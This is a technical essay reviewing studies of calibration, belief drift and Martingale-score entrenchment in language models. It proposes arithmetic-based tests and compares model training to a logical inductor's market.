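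Early tests on language models used data that the models made up. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Tosses that a model makes up contain no information about the coin, so the tenth new toss should come up heads as often as the first, averaged over many runs. The model's predictions can still shift within a single run as it reads its own output. Most models passed over 25 new tosses, and GPT-4 was the main exception. More models failed over 100 new tosses. In a similar test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from the expected pattern.

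Falck and colleagues conclude that the way these models learn from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. They also note that small errors add up over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each toss has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Failure on long sequences is therefore weaker evidence against a model than failure on short ones.

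Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked small models for a long list of answers to the same question, each drawn from the model's own probabilities. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This drift lowered accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly but 50% with this procedure. Starting the list with five independently drawn answers brought accuracy back to 78%.

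Kim and colleagues then trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. With five starting answers, this training also lowered Llama's ECE on the common-sense questions from 0.107 to 0.067. But on a set of science questions with one starting answer, the ECE was 0.194, worse than the 0.125 from asking directly. Stability doesn't guarantee calibration, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that always gives 50% never drifts, however often it is right.

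In these two studies, the model received neither new facts nor any useful new computation. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, came closer to logical uncertainty by testing whether beliefs change predictably as a model reasons. They fitted a straight line to the changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability before a step of reasoning, $\Delta b$ is the change after it, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the line doesn't explain. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model entrenches its first opinion.

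He et al. used three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. These scores are for models that wrote a chain of thought with no special instructions.

| | Forecasts | Contested opinions | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
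| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these scores except GPT-4o's on forecasts are statistically distinguishable from zero. They apply to each step, so even small scores compound. With a score of 0.05, a 10-point difference between the probabilities of two statements grows to about 16 points after ten steps, since $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$.

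With a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, including those from prompts that told models to think critically or to defend their first view. The three negative scores all came from the paper acceptance task when models were told to defend their first view, so the instruction had the opposite of its intended effect there. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, no score was distinguishable from zero.

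In forecasting, higher scores were associated with worse Brier scores, but He and colleagues report finding no such link for paper acceptance. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and estimated the belief it expressed, so the scores measure how confident the writing sounds. Its estimates correlated well with those of other models and two people.

### What a test on calculations would need

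More computation alone couldn't settle any of these three kinds of question. He and colleagues also didn't systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Kim and colleagues ran a small preliminary test on 50 problems from GSM8K, in which a model wrote one solution after another. The solutions drifted at first and then became more consistent. But the test compared embeddings (numerical summaries of the text), so it doesn't show whether any probability drifted.

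Applying the Martingale Score to calculations would raise a problem that matters less for opinions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to some arithmetical claims and 40% to others, before working any of them out. In fact, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are true. The model then does the arithmetic correctly and becomes certain of every answer. The average probability rises by 20 points in the first group and falls by 20 points in the second, so the score is

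$$\frac{0.2 - (-0.2)}{0.6 - 0.4} = 2.$$

That is far above anything in the table, even though the model's reasoning was perfect, because its first guesses were underconfident. A positive score can therefore come from reasoning that entrenches the first guesses or from first guesses that were underconfident, and telling these apart requires the correct answers. The score can also miss predictable changes in a model's probabilities. If a model adds five percentage points to every probability at every step, the slope is zero because the change doesn't depend on the starting probability.

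Researchers could fix a claim about a calculation in advance, such as "8,347 × 6,129 is greater than 51 million", then interrupt the model at several points to ask for its probability that the claim is true. They could check whether the changes in probability were predictable and, because the correct answers are available, whether the probabilities were calibrated. Fixing the claim in advance matters because the probability of whichever answer the model ends up choosing tends to rise anyway.

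### Does the signal behind an answer behave like evidence?

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests confidence against a theory from neuroscience of how an ideal observer makes a single decision. The observer receives evidence $\Delta$ for one of two answers, but perceives it with noise, as $d = \Delta + \epsilon$. The observer chooses an answer by the sign of $d$, and the farther $d$ is from zero, the more likely the answer is to be right.

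This leads to a surprising prediction about mistakes. Let the noise have standard deviation 1, and let the evidence favour the correct answer. These are the average distances of $d$ from zero:

| | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence ($\Delta = 0.5$) | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Strong evidence ($\Delta = 2$) | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Stronger evidence makes the observer more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong, because when noise does overturn strong evidence, it does so only narrowly. On a graph of confidence against evidence strength, the lines for right and wrong answers spread apart in a pattern Kumaran and colleagues call a folded X. A signal can predict correctness well without showing this pattern.

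They measured $d$ as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answer tokens. In the simplest tasks, models compared the contrast, size or shape of things in images. The strength of the evidence was known, and irrelevant details such as position varied from image to image in place of noise. Among images of equal difficulty, all four models were more often correct when the score difference was larger. The folded X appeared in every case but one, where confidence in wrong answers stayed flat.

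The pattern also appeared when models judged which of two cities has more people. Qwen 2.5 7B was right on only 62% of these pairs, so a model can be unreliable and still have an orderly confidence signal.

Kumaran and colleagues also had Qwen decide whether to keep each of its contrast judgments, telling it to abstain unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It kept only 12% of its answers, and 99.95% of those were correct. They describe this as close to optimal, and its choice of which answers to keep was. But 91% of the answers it withheld were also correct, so it was much too cautious for a 60% threshold.

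This fits a limit that Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests show that the signal puts answers in the right order, but any signal that rises and falls with the true probability would pass them. To find out whether the signal is itself a probability, researchers would have to vary the evidence's reliability separately from its strength.

None of the tasks requires a written calculation. The closest is judging whether an image, blurred to varying degrees, contains equal numbers of two kinds of object, which requires counting. The signal still helped predict correctness after accounting for the amount of blur, but the folded X disappeared. As the image got sharper, confidence in wrong answers stayed flat for Gemini Flash 3 and rose for Qwen. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure because nobody knows how blur translates into evidence for one answer over the other, so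 the theory makes no definite prediction.

Multiplication has a similar difficulty. Dropping a carry is different from noise that narrowly pushes an answer over a boundary, and a model may be just as confident in the result as in a correct one. A better arithmetic test would be to ask the model whether 8,347 × 6,129 is above or below another number, and vary how far that number is from the product. If the model estimates products roughly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with sums, the theory predicts that it will be least confident in its mistakes when the other number is far away.

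Kumaran and colleagues also cite other work of theirs from 2026 as evidence that models use confidence to decide what to do, and that stated confidence and the signal in the answer scores affect behaviour independently. If so, a model could pass these tests on its token probabilities and still fail them on the percentages it writes.

### The distant digit again

A logical inductor, the process described in *Logical Induction*, assigns probabilities that no efficient betting strategy can exploit. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of pi, it eventually gives each possible value of such a digit a probability of one tenth. None of the studies above measures the probabilities language models give to such digits, but the coin-tossing experiment is relevant because a model that can't compute the digits and doesn't know their source can't distinguish a list labeling each one odd or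 even from a list of coin tosses. The results suggest that most of the older models in that experiment would keep roughly the right frequency of odd and even over a short list but drift from it over a longer one.

That is different from asking for a digit outright. A base model might give each digit a probability of about 10% only because digits are about equally common in its training text. An assistant might put nearly all its probability on one digit because of its post-training, but still state a confidence of 10% when asked. Researchers should therefore record both the token probabilities and the stated confidence. They should also avoid pi, since its digits are widely published. They could instead use a digit that a computer can check, such as the fiftieth decimal digit of the square root of a large random number.

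Prime numbers would make a harder test, because splitting the probability evenly between prime and not prime gives the wrong answer. A random number of about a hundred digits has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. The chance is about 1 in 92 if the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and zero otherwise. A model that answers at once could easily use the last digit but could not test whether the number is prime, so its probabilities would show whether it makes good use of the little computation it can do.

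### Does training play the part of the market?

A logical inductor works like a market. Betting strategies buy and sell bets on statements, and each day's prices are the inductor's probabilities for that day. No finite set of answers can prove that something isn't a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, because the definition concerns only long-run behavior. A logical inductor could price $A$ at 0.7 and "not $A$" at 0.5 for a million days. The failures above therefore don't refute a comparison between language models and logical inductors, and successes wouldn't confirm it.

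It is also unclear what would count as the long run for a language model. A logical inductor keeps receiving newly proved theorems, and betting strategies that predicted them well gain influence over its prices. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it starts every conversation with the same probabilities, regardless of what it worked out in earlier ones. It can learn a little within a conversation, but not reliably, as GPT-4.1's results in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment show.

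Training is a more plausible counterpart to the market. Under Paleka and colleagues' pricing rule, a trader's profit from moving a price equals the fall in log loss when a model makes the same change to its probability. Nakkiran and colleagues claim that training removes every adjustment that is easy to learn, which would mean that no simple trader can still profit. Base models that answer immediately are well calibrated, which supports the claim for traders who look only at the model's confidence in its top answer.

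The comparison does not hold for more capable traders. The models in Finzi and colleagues' experiment never learned rule 30, so a trader running the short program for it would win every bet against them. A logical inductor would eventually learn to match that program, because the program is efficient.

Another difference is that proofs settle the bets in a logical inductor's market, whereas a base model's loss depends on the next token in a text. If most texts repeat a mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. Post-training then replaces log loss with rewards, which can favour overconfidence.

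Training also doesn't directly compare related statements. The texts that affect a model's probability for $A$ may be quite separate from those that affect its probability for "not $A$", and nothing penalizes the model for an inconsistency between the two until someone asks about both. Paleka and colleagues' forecaster effectively added such a market after training, but the benefits were limited to the relations it traded on.

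A finite test could still measure how far a model is from the ideal. Researchers could choose a family of statements that a fast program can decide, such as the cells of rule 30 or the last digits of products, and calculate how much a trader running that program would earn by betting at the model's probabilities. Repeating this during training would show whether the profit falls, and how quickly. Logical induction requires only that such profits stay bounded in the long run, so it doesn't specify how quickly they should fall.
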